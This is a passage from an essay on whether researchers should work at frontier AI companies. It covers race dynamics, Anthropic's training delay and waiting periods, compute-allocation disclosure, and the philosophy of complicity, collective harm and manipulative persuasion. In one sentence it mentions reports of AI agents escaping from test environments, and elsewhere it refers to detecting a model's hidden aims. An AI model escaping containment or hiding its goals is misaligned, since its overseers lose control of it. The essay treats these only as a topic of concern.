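Since Karnofsky said this, both Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. Their endorsements make the race look much more like a coordination problem than he allowed. But a company can sincerely want to slow down with the others and still speed up when one of them withdraws. If Anthropic left the race, OpenAI would still have Google to worry about. So Karnofsky may still be right about what the other companies would do if Anthropic withdrew, even though his explanation of why they race looks weaker than it did.

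He may also have underestimated how much the followers depend on the leaders. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of stronger American ones (distillation), and they could steal only what American companies had already developed. If an American company paused for six weeks and a Chinese company that relies on its models slowed to two thirds of its usual speed as a result, the Chinese company would close the gap by four weeks instead of six. The effect is presumably smaller between Anthropic and OpenAI, which do far more of their own research.

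Buterin's main objection is that everyone who races can make the same argument. He compares Alexander's plan with a bluntly nationalistic post by an American technology entrepreneur and finds that, despite their different tones, both argue much the same thing: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good side, and so we must build it before the bad side does. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, at least two of them are wrong, but all three have a reason to go faster, and each one's progress alarms the other two.

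Buterin uses one of Alexander's own ideas to argue against the plan. In an essay from the 2010s, Alexander praised methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Logical debate is one such method, since true claims are easier to support with evidence, whereas violence works equally well whoever uses it. Racing seems to be like violence in this respect, because more computing power and better engineers will put any company ahead, whatever its values. Buterin prefers a rule of treating others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

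This is a strong objection to relying on one's own sense of being careful, and Zarkesh's letter suggests that Anthropic's staff have a motive to think badly of their competitors. But some companies may still be more careful than others, and outsiders can compare what the companies publish about their tests, how they handle accidents and what they give up for safety. An employee who stays because of that comparison has a better reason than one who stays because their colleagues seem decent. If Karnofsky is right that some rivals would race regardless, following Buterin's rule would not stop them.

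### Surrender, disarmament and the second militia

Alexander replied to Buterin that he also wanted a bargain. In the passage Pace quotes, his first choice is a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. He accepts that these companies may fail to agree on one, but he rejects the idea that, if bargaining fails, people should pick the side they think is better and press it to surrender.

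He offered four analogies. He thinks both major American parties lie constantly, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and would not ask their candidates to drop out halfway through a race. He thinks war is evil, but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons by treaty, but would not want one country to disarm while its enemies stayed armed. He hates Twitter, but stays on it because otherwise bad people would dominate public debate.

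The analogies show that it can be right to take part in a contest one wishes had never begun, but they capture the danger of AI less well. A Ukrainian victory doesn't carry a substantial risk of killing everyone, and a country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without firing one. A company that wins the race to superintelligence, however, will have built what its employees fear. Alexander acknowledges that none of the analogies is perfect.

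Pace tried to give analogies that include this danger. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterward. In another, any country that fires more than 100 nuclear weapons will cause human extinction. One country is secretly building enough of them to blackmail the world, and another responds by racing to do so first. Pace asked whether a government that had stopped the first offender should reward the second or punish it too.

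Most people would punish both. But a government can arrest both militias, and an engineer at Anthropic has no such power. If the engineer quits, both companies carry on. The two analogies make a good argument for governments to restrain every AI company, including the careful ones, which is roughly Alexander's Plan A.

Pace's other examples are closer to the employee's choice. In one, a new social network is so addictive that its users are dying, and some people build an equally deadly competitor, planning to fix it once everyone has joined. Pace asks whether to join the competitor or condemn it too. In the last, a company that used to work on AI safety begins building a doomsday device like its rival's, because its people are more upstanding and "slightly smarter about safety". This example depends largely on the word "slightly". If the company's device were half as likely as its rival's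 to kill everyone, many people would hesitate before telling its safety staff to leave. Alexander and Pace seem to disagree mainly about how much safer the world would be with the better company in front, which an analogy can't settle.

### Whether a company would spend its lead on safety

A lead helps only if the careful company does something different with it. Suppose humanity would have a 60 per cent chance of surviving if the careful company reached superintelligence first and a 40 per cent chance if another company did, and that the careful company has a 50 per cent chance of being first. Then c is 0.5. If resignations cut the careful company's chance of being first to 40 per cent, c falls to 0.48. If they also raise the chance of a pause by 0.05, as before, the overall chance of survival rises slightly, from 0.58 to 0.585.

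Now suppose the gap is much wider, 90 per cent against 10. At the start c is again 0.5, but the same resignations reduce it to 0.42 and overall survival to 0.54. Two people can therefore agree on c as well, and still disagree about quitting because only one of them trusts the careful company to use its lead. (If the people who resign are the ones who would have made its AI safe, the 90 per cent falls too, and quitting looks worse still.)

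The best recent evidence is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had forced the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

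If those gaps are right, an American company that paused alone would probably be overtaken by another within a few months, but if all of them paused, Chinese companies could take up to a year to catch up. Under Plan C, then, an agreement among the leading companies would gain more time than the most careful company could gain by moving even faster.

The delay itself probably gained very little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated its effect using a model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay put back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic postponed a training run but continued its research, so the run can use whatever the company has learned by the time it begins in January. For the same reason,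 Anthropic may have lost less than six weeks of its lead.

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier capabilities teams to alignment and security work. The world had only about 600 technical AI safety researchers in 2025, so this reassignment could matter more than the delay if the employees stay in their new posts and do the work well. The reassignment is also close to what Irving wants a pausing company to do with its staff. But the delay differed from the conditional pause he describes, because Anthropic announced it when it was already under way, with a restart planned for January, and did not make its length depend on what OpenAI or Google did.

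Amodei also committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He suggested that the law should require all companies to wait 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of both ideas. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The gain is modest because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei said in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock concluded that his proposals would not provide that much time.

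Häggström (2026) was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's call for a slower pace to a proposal to drive at 50. After reading about the 14 days, he raised the 50 to 85, and he thinks the only sensible course is to stop the car.

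These criticisms concern how much time the measures gain. The measures matter more as evidence of Anthropic's character, since the company accepted some disadvantage without an accident or a law forcing it to. But Plan C relies on the careful company making a far harder decision, to hold back a model that might be the most valuable product ever made, just when its rivals were closest. A company that will delay a training run for six weeks might not do that, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its earlier pledge to halt development is a reason for doubt.

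Amodei does not describe his strategy as Plan C either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic as a middle way between building AI recklessly and leaving it to authoritarian powers, and calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe. His November essay says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using the market to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. According to Lifland, the same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

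So an engineer who stays at Anthropic for the sake of Plan C is counting on a pause that the chief executive has not promised and doesn't favour. A race to the top also gives a company less reason to want the lead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei admits. If a race to the top is the strategy, Anthropic still needs people who develop good safety practices but could manage with fewer who make its models more powerful.

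Outsiders could learn more about a company's intentions from how it uses its computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide it, and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of its computing power and raises other research, including safety, from 4 to 11 per cent. Most of the freed computing power goes to serving customers. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the stage at which AI rapidly improves itself by about a year, far longer than any of Anthropic's measures would.

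Such a disclosure would have to cover the whole company. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, most of the freed computing power went to other models, so figures for one project would have made the company look much more restrained than it was. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as safety research, which is difficult for work like reinforcement learning from human feedback.

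A series of disclosures would show what a company does when it pulls ahead, while a single one would show only how it behaves now. If Anthropic's lead grew from two months to four and the share of computing power for safety rose with it, an employee would have some reason to believe that the company wanted the lead for the purpose Alexander describes. If the lead grew but the extra computing power went into the next model, the employee would learn that too, probably before the decision on which Plan C depends.

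## Whether it is wrong to take part in work that others would do anyway

Under Plan C, careful people help build something they fear, because less careful people would otherwise build it first. Someone could accept every forecast behind that plan and still think that a decent person should have no part in the work. If they are right, urging researchers to leave may be justified even though it makes the field less careful, as the selection argument implies.

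### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, imagined a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George declines because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research more zealously. The older chemist admits that he is making the offer partly because this man alarms him.

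Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences for everyone's well-being. Williams thought they would find this case easy and say that George should take the job, since his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. He thought that this answer was wrong and that they reached it too easily.

Williams objected to what he called negative responsibility. This is the utilitarian view that if George knows refusing will lead to a worse outcome, he is responsible for that outcome, even though another man will do the research. Williams thought that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments around which he has built his life, but utilitarians expect him to set it aside as soon as another man's ambitions mean that doing so would lead to a better outcome. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity,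 because George would no longer be acting on his own convictions.

A utilitarian might try to account for this by counting George's misery as a reason against taking the job. Williams replied that if taking the job is right, a consistent utilitarian has to regard George's guilt as irrational and give it little or no weight. And George's reluctance expresses his belief that the work is wrong; he doesn't see it as an unpleasant sensation to weigh against a salary.

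Williams thought other considerations could outweigh integrity. In his other example, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, though he denied that this was obvious. A researcher who expects careless companies to kill everyone may think their choice is more like Jim's than George's. But Jim knows what his choice will achieve and the captives are begging him to accept, while a researcher who joins a frontier AI company can only guess at the result, and most of the people at risk have never heard of the choice.

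Integrity is an awkward basis for a public appeal because such an appeal can move only people who already object to the work. George has a reason to refuse because he already opposes the weapons, but an engineer who sees nothing wrong with frontier AI betrays no conviction by building it. An appeal to integrity may therefore dissuade safety-minded people even more disproportionately than a warning about the danger, which could also persuade people who doubt that the danger is real.

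Someone who talks George out of the job also cannot claim to have reduced the number of people doing wrong, since one chemist will do the research either way. Science for Peace, an organisation of scientists and others, makes a similar point about pledges to consider the consequences of a job before accepting it. It argues that a scientist's responsibility goes beyond leaving the work to someone else. The persuader may still be giving George good advice about how to live, but that is a different aim from making the weapons less dangerous.

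### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, examined the defence that the older chemist offers George. Glover noticed that it would also seem to excuse working as a hired killer or as the overseer of a gas chamber, because someone else would always take the job. Most people reject the defence in those cases, but Glover believed that only consequences matter, and he thought this made the defence very hard to refute.

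Glover looked for consequences that a weapons scientist might overlook. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful research, whereas the rival who would take it instead probably wouldn't choose other work for its usefulness. A scientist who accepts makes weapons research slightly more respectable among colleagues, and will look like a hypocrite when campaigning against it. Glover also warned that scientists who accept the job planning to work as slowly as they can without getting fired may find it hard to keep such deceit out of the rest of their lives.

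These side effects usually count against taking the job, but Glover admitted that they might not be enough to rule it out for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects. George fits that description fairly well, but most people with an offer from a frontier AI company could earn a comfortable living elsewhere.

Glover also replied to Williams. He took the idea of refusing to take part, whatever others do, from the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admired people who live like this. But he thought that they sometimes keep their own hands clean in ways that leave others worse off, and that we can admire someone's character without thinking they chose correctly. He also doubted that strong moral feelings are a reliable guide. An atheist who had to go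 to church as a child may still feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday. A researcher's revulsion at working for an AI company could similarly be left over from years among friends who disapproved of such jobs, or it could be a response to a real wrong. To find out which, the researcher has to examine the reasons behind it.

Some harms are made up of contributions too small for anyone to notice. In Glover's example, 100 bandits each steal the lunch of a different villager, a plate of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from each of the 100 plates instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover concluded that small contributions to a harm of this kind count as fractions of it, so taking a hundredth of each of 100 lunches is as bad as taking one whole lunch.

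Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a more disturbing version of the example, in which a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the current through a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. The victims end up in agony, though no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit believed that pain can increase imperceptibly, and that each torturer therefore does a great deal of harm across the thousand victims. But he preferred to say that each torturer acts wrongly because the torturers together cause terrible suffering, an explanation that people who disagreed with him about imperceptible pain could also accept.

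Parfit considered two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither person changed what happened to him, but they killed him together and both did wrong. The same reasoning applies to a thousand researchers who each say, truthfully, that AI would be just as dangerous without them. It also answers part of the defence that someone else would do the work, because everyone who would take a pretraining job if the others refused belongs to a group that could stop the work by refusing together.

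George has a better excuse than the gunmen, however, because he would do less harm than his rival, while each gunman did as much as the other. Parfit's reasoning therefore seems to imply that an engineer who speeds up dangerous work acts wrongly even if the next candidate would speed it up just as much, but it doesn't clearly imply this about an engineer who takes the job to slow the work down and succeeds.

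### Small chances of a very large harm

Shelly Kagan (2011) argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* that people in such groups can make a difference. He imagined a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Of every 25 purchases, 24 change nothing and one causes 25 more chickens to suffer. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order, so each purchase causes one more chicken to suffer in expectation (1/25 × 25). Customers who say that buying one chicken made no difference are usually right about the outcome, but when they bought it they ignored the chance of triggering an order.

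The potential harm from AI is so large that even a very small chance of it matters. Suppose that one more researcher raises the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by one in 100 million. If nobody else would have done the work, taking the job causes 80 deaths in expectation. The table shows how that figure changes if other people would have done some or all of it.

| If the researcher refuses | Expected deaths from accepting |
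|---|---|
| Nobody does the work | 80 |
| Others do two thirds of it | About 27 |
| An equally careful person does all of it | 0 |
| A less careful person does it and adds 1.2 in 100 million | −16 (16 lives saved) |

The figures are invented, but they show the difference between two excuses that people often confuse. "My part is too small to matter" is a poor excuse, since almost nobody ever does anything as harmful as causing 80 deaths. Parfit made the same point about engineers who design nuclear reactors. If they ignored every one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous fault, there would soon be a disaster, because there are many reactors, each with many components. "Someone else would do it" is a much better excuse if it is true. In the last row, Kagan's method leads to the same advice the older chemist gave George.

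Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, doubts that expected harm explains what is wrong in all these cases. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post that defends the method, describes one of her reasons, which comes from *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* (Budolfson 2018). Businesses keep buffers, so someone who knows how a supply chain works may be confident that one purchase is nowhere near the point where it would change anything. The same could happen at an AI company. If a training run has three weeks of slack in its schedule and a resignation would set the work back by one week, an insider who knows this can expect that resigning won't delay the run. This matters less to someone trying to persuade many people, because five such resignations would use up the slack and delay the run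 by two weeks.

Kagan thought that even when a harm builds up gradually, some single act must make a noticeable difference. Nefsky had already argued in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that he hadn't shown this. Removing sand one grain at a time eventually destroys a heap, but there may be no particular grain whose removal does it. A company's willingness to listen to objections may disappear in a similar way. After a hundred departures nobody objects to anything, even though no single departure seemed to matter.

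The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) argues that whenever many acts together cause harm, either each does a very small amount or a few do a great deal, and the expected harm of each act is much the same either way. This seems right for a company that becomes slightly less careful each time someone leaves, even if nobody notices at the time.

Nefsky argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that an act can help to bring about or prevent an outcome without making a difference by itself. A researcher who refuses a job could be helping to slow AI down in this sense, and one who stays and argues for more tests could be helping to make it safe. Her view gives people a reason to do one or the other even if neither act would make a difference by itself, but it doesn't show which is better.

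### Who is complicit

People can share the blame for a wrong that others mainly commit. Philosophers call this complicity, and they disagree about what creates it. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes the puzzle that Kutz, a philosopher, started from. People normally think they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled whether it happened. But when a large group does enormous harm, each member may truthfully say that neither condition applies to them. Kutz's main example was the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which any one airman could say that the city would have burned even without him.

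Kutz (2000), in *Complicity*, argued that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own part made a difference. Taking part intentionally means intending to do one's share of something that the group does together. In one of his examples, two robbers recruit a driver and buy a shotgun from a dealer who fails to check the customer's police record. The driver takes part in the robbery because he knows he is helping with one, even if he doesn't know that the target is a bank. The dealer does not take part, although his carelessness may have made more difference to the crime than the driver's help did.

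Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin gave contribution a larger role in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They distinguished people who plan and carry out a wrong together from those who are complicit because they contribute to other people's wrongdoing. How complicit someone is depends on how bad the wrong is, how central their contribution was, and how freely and knowingly they made it. Sharing the wrongdoers' purpose makes complicity worse, but someone can be complicit without sharing it. On this view, the careless gun dealer bears some blame too.

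If it is wrong to build frontier AI under present conditions, a pretraining researcher is seriously at fault on both accounts. The researcher intends to help train the most capable model possible, which is also the company's aim, and the contribution is central. Lepora and Goodin might even count a senior pretraining researcher as one of the principal wrongdoers.

The two accounts can lead to different judgments of an alignment researcher. For Kutz, much depends on what the researcher intends to take part in. One researcher might see the job as building powerful AI that behaves well, which is the company's own project. Another might do the same experiments only to limit the damage from models that the company would build anyway. It seems odd that their complicity could differ when their work is identical. Lepora and Goodin would look more at what the work contributes. A method for detecting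 a model's hidden aims may contribute very little to building the next model, whereas a method that makes the model follow instructions may be what allows the company to sell it.

A cleaner at the same company is a useful test case for these theories, because a theory that blamed cleaners as much as engineers would be hard to believe. The cleaner may intend only to clean an office for a wage. The company needs clean offices, but the cleaner's contribution is far from central, and the cleaner may know nothing about the danger. Lepora and Goodin would therefore assign the cleaner little or no blame. The answer is less clear under Kutz's account, since a cleaner who believes in the company's mission could be said to take part in it.

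*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* offers another way to distinguish between these jobs. It argues that people can be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles that make up the organisation. A cleaner could do the same work at a hospital, and an alignment researcher could do some of theirs at a university. But the job of training a frontier model exists only because a company has decided to build one.

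Recruiters can be more complicit than the people they recruit. If one pretraining researcher makes a central contribution, someone who knowingly brings in ten has helped produce ten such contributions. People who urge staff to quit create openings for replacements, but they don't share the company's purpose, and the replacements make their own decisions. Williams drew a similar distinction in the case of Jim. If Jim refuses and a soldier shoots the captives, the deaths result from Jim's refusal, but Jim has not made the soldier shoot. Williams thought that Jim might still be responsible in some sense, and a persuader who could easily foresee a worse replacement should probably accept responsibility in that sense too.

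### Risking lives without consent

All this assumes that building frontier AI is wrong. The most direct argument for this view is that companies are exposing everyone on Earth to a risk of death without asking them. Mowshowitz titled one section of his reply to Alexander "Building a Thing That Might Kill Everyone is Deontologically Evil". Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best results. Mowshowitz says he isn't a deontologist, but he agrees with the title.

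Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but accepts much of the case against it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he argued that a private firm should never have the power to endanger all of humanity by building superintelligence. He doesn't think that cures or economic growth justify building it with today's understanding of how to make it safe. In his view, only the prospect that someone else will build it anyway could justify the attempt.

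Imposing a risk on people without their consent can't always be wrong, because everyone who drives puts pedestrians in slight danger. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing people to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving roughly passes this test, since most pedestrians also travel in vehicles or depend on goods that arrive in them, and voters can change the speed limit. Frontier AI does worse, because a few companies decide how much risk to take, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would include people who never use AI.

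The risk is also much larger than societies usually tolerate. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety, has suggested an upper limit of one in 10,000 a year for the risk of death that an industry imposes on a member of the public. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade comes to at least 1 per cent a year, which is 100 times the limit. His estimate covers AI as a whole, but a company responsible for only a tenth of that risk would still exceed the limit tenfold.

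Even if the company acts wrongly, it is harder to show that an employee does. In the earlier example, a researcher raised each person's chance of dying by one in 100 million, which is well within the limit. If the rule against imposing risk applied only to individuals, a company could get round it by dividing a dangerous project among enough staff. Parfit's torturers divided their work in this way, so the rule has to cover what people do together. Showing that a pretraining researcher acts wrongly therefore requires a theory of complicity as well as a limit on risk.

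If both are true, the researcher does wrong by staying, even if a careless person would take over. Urging the researcher to leave is then like urging someone to stop doing anything else that is wrong. Defenders of these jobs have several replies, but a reply that excuses an employee doesn't always excuse a recruiter.

### The lesser evil

One reply is that somebody will impose the risk anyway, so careful people may impose a smaller one. Carlsmith has this justification in mind, and Jim would use it to defend shooting one captive to save nineteen. It is persuasive if the facts are right, because a rule that forbade careful people to reduce a danger would keep them innocent but sacrifice the lives it was meant to protect. But the captives had asked Jim to help, whereas the public has not asked Anthropic to build superintelligence before a less careful company does, and might prefer governments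 to stop both companies.

An employee can use this reply only if their own work makes the outcome less bad. The older chemist had good reason to think this was true of George, because he knew the post, the candidate and the rival. Someone who encourages 300 students to apply to AI companies knows none of these things about most of the students. Some will take jobs that speed up the least careful company, and others will join a careful one without being any more careful than the people they displace. The lesser-evil argument may therefore excuse an individual researcher, or a recruiter who fills a particular post, but it does little to excuse a general appeal to join the industry.

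### Reducing the harm from inside

Other employees reply that they are there to make the work less dangerous. Lepora and Goodin discuss doctors who treat prisoners between sessions of torture. A doctor who helps the torturers by keeping a prisoner alive for the next session is complicit. But the prisoner may be in agony and want treatment, so giving it can still be right. Complicity is a reason against doing something, but other reasons can outweigh it.

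This fits an alignment or security researcher well, particularly one whose methods do little to speed up the next release, but not someone who works mainly on pretraining and occasionally argues for caution with colleagues. Carlsmith holds that one person can do good inside a harmful organisation. He also believes that some safety researchers at AI companies are acting permissibly as well as usefully, but he offers this as a strong intuition about people he knows, so it will be less persuasive to anyone who doesn't already share it.

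*A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* quotes Arthur Galston, a biologist whose early research on plant chemicals contributed to the development of Agent Orange, the defoliant that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. Galston thought that scientists worried about the consequences of their work should stay involved with it to the end. He stayed involved by campaigning against the spraying as a university professor, which is closer to what Benton and Bengio have done than to staying at an AI company.

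Recruiters can use this reply if they recruit for jobs that reduce the harm. A fellowship that trains evaluators and helps them find evaluation work has good grounds for using it. If a company later moves some of them to pretraining, the fellowship bears little blame for the first few, but more if it keeps sending people after seeing this happen. Someone who recruits engineers for any job a company offers has much weaker grounds, since most of those jobs make AI more powerful.

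### Doubt about the size of the risk

Many AI researchers would say that they aren't exposing anyone to a serious risk, because they think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction. Someone who has considered the evidence and honestly believes this is much less blameworthy than a colleague who expects a catastrophe and carries on. Lepora and Goodin make blame depend partly on what a person knows. But a sincere mistake doesn't reduce the risk to other people.

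The doubt also has to be very strong. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk of extinction within ten years is 10 per cent, the lowest figure Hubinger fears, and an 80 per cent chance that it is zero. For that researcher, the overall risk is 2 per cent over the decade, or about one in 500 a year, which is still 20 times the British limit. The researcher would have to give Hubinger's figure less than a 1 per cent chance of being right to bring the risk below the limit. That is a lot of confidence to have when the people who build these systems disagree about the question.

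A recruiter can make the same reply if they share the doubt, but not if they believe in the danger, even if every recruit is sincerely unworried. Suppose a brilliant engineer thinks the danger is science fiction, and a supporter of Plan C persuades them to help Anthropic stay ahead. The engineer's doubt may excuse the engineer, but the supporter has knowingly added to the risk and has to justify doing so as the lesser evil.

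## What a persuader owes to the person persuaded and to everyone else

People who persuade others often say that they only gave an opinion and the listener made the decision. How far this excuses them depends on what the listener knew. An engineer recruited by a supporter of Plan C is an adult who could have refused, and if the engineer knew the relevant facts and weighed them, the decision is largely the engineer's own. But if the supporter exaggerated Anthropic's lead or hid a recruitment bonus, the engineer was misled, and the supporter bears much of the responsibility.

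The excuse that listeners decide for themselves also gets weaker as the audience grows. Nobody can foresee what one student will do after a lecture, but a speaker who has given it ten times and seen about 20 in every 1,000 students change their plans can predict the effect of the eleventh fairly well. Even though those students decide freely, the speaker still has to ask whether their decisions will do good.

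A listener can consent only on their own behalf. A researcher who quits after hearing a warning has accepted the loss of a salary, but if someone careless fills the vacancy, the people this endangers did not agree to the risk. So a persuader owes the listener respect for their judgement, and owes it to everyone else to have a good reason to think the advice will help.

### Informing, advising, pressing and shaming

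Suppose Maria thinks her friend Tom should quit his job in pretraining. She can inform him by sending reports of AI agents escaping from test environments, or advise him by telling him what she would do in his place and why. She can also press him by raising the subject every time they meet, or shame him by letting him know that their friends think less of him.

Philosophers disagree about what separates manipulation from legitimate influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several accounts, two of which fit Maria's options well. On the first, manipulation is a kind of trickery. Robert Noggle defined it as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, as when a belief is false or a fear is out of proportion. Maria would be manipulating Tom in this sense if she thought the risk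 of catastrophe was 10 per cent and told him it was 50.

On the other account, manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is the best choice but takes it to stay on good terms with her. If Tom resigns to keep his friends while still believing his work is harmless, Maria has changed what he does without giving him a reason he accepts.

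A persuader chooses which facts to present and how, even when only informing people, which looks like the safest option. Patients seem more willing to have an operation if they hear that 90 per cent survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die. Similarly, a recruiter would probably mention a 90 per cent chance that humanity survives, while a campaigner would probably describe the same estimate as a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

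Shaming is harder to judge. A guilt trip makes people feel more guilt than they should, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it may not be manipulative to make someone feel guilty about something seriously immoral. Whether Maria manipulates Tom by shaming him would then depend on whether his job is wrong, which is what they disagree about. The political theorist Keith Dowding thinks persuaders in a democracy should not appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. Maria and Tom could both agree to that test, and Maria passes it if she would be ashamed to do Tom's job. But she could still press him too hard, since sincere disapproval from a whole circle of friends is hard to resist whether or not it is justified.

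Even giving someone good reasons can be disrespectful. The philosopher George Tsai argues that rational persuasion is sometimes paternalistic, because it comes from distrust in the other person's ability to weigh evidence about their own good. Bondy (2024) replies that it is paternalistic, if at all, only in the narrower sense of interfering with someone's inquiry to improve their beliefs. Neither charge fits Maria perfectly, because she is worried mainly about other people's lives, not Tom's own good. But she could still insult him in the way Tsai describes. Tom works with frontier models every day, and if she sends him an article each week explaining that they are dangerous, he may learn only that she thinks he hasn't noticed.

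Maria can still speak up. Marcia Baron, another philosopher, treats manipulativeness as an excess of influence, and thinks that too little influence is also a failing, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home without trying to stop them. Someone who believes that a friend's work could kill people but is too polite to mention it has that failing.

People who expect extinction may feel that the stakes excuse almost any method. Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong, and a standard counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But unlike the interrogator, Maria doesn't know whether succeeding would save lives, since Tom's departure could make AI safer or more dangerous. Tom would also listen to an honest argument. And a movement that asks governments to believe its warnings could lose much of its credibility if journalists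 find that its members exaggerate those warnings to their friends.

### Uncertainty, interests and losses

An honest persuader has to admit uncertainty about both how dangerous AI is and whether the listener's choice would help. People in this dispute often put numbers on the danger, but they are much less open about their doubts over the effect of the choice. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 30 per cent might think it only 60 per cent likely that a particular resignation would reduce it. A researcher about to give up a job needs the second figure at least as much as the first.

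Almost everybody who gives this advice also wants something from the listener. Companies want staff, and their employees may own shares that rise in value if recruitment goes well. In his letter, Bengio asked people to leave the companies and help organisations such as his own. Campaign groups' interest is less obvious. A resignation is more believable when the researcher gives up more by leaving, so a group that wants publicity benefits from the researcher's loss. If an engineer's shares vest in two months, a friend would probably suggest waiting, but a publicist might prefer that the engineer leave now.

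The persuader seldom shares the losses that can come with leaving a job. A foreign engineer whose visa depends on the employer may have to leave the country, and someone with a family may lose health insurance. A persuader who cares about the listener will ask about these risks before recommending anything, and can offer practical help such as introductions to other employers. In the 2023 version of its advice, 80,000 Hours suggested that people save enough to live on for at least 6 to 12 months, whatever their career. Such savings help people who join an AI company as well as those who leave one, and make either decision easier to reverse.

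### Advice that is right for most listeners

Suppose 1,000 people who could get jobs at frontier AI companies attend a lecture. Of these, 900 would be right to refuse, because they would take ordinary capabilities jobs. The other 100 are unusually careful and could work in security or evaluation, so they would do more good by accepting. The speaker tells everyone to refuse, which is the right advice for only 900 of them.

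But careful people are more likely to heed a warning. If 40 of the 100 heed it and only 36 of the 900 do, then 40 of the 76 people who follow the advice should have done the opposite. The speaker could truthfully say that the advice suited most of the audience, even though it misled most of the people who acted on it.

Encouragement can misfire in the same way. An appeal to join an AI company and push it to act ethically may do little to persuade a scrupulous student who doubts they would have much influence, but it may give an ambitious student a noble reason to take a job they already wanted for the pay.

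A persuader can reduce the problem by saying whom the advice is for. One anonymous expert surveyed by 80,000 Hours, for example, favoured taking a capabilities job to learn skills if the person kept friends who worried about AI and kept reading about the danger, but opposed it otherwise. The same expert favoured taking a very senior job to lobby inside the company for work on the risk, but opposed taking a junior one for that purpose.

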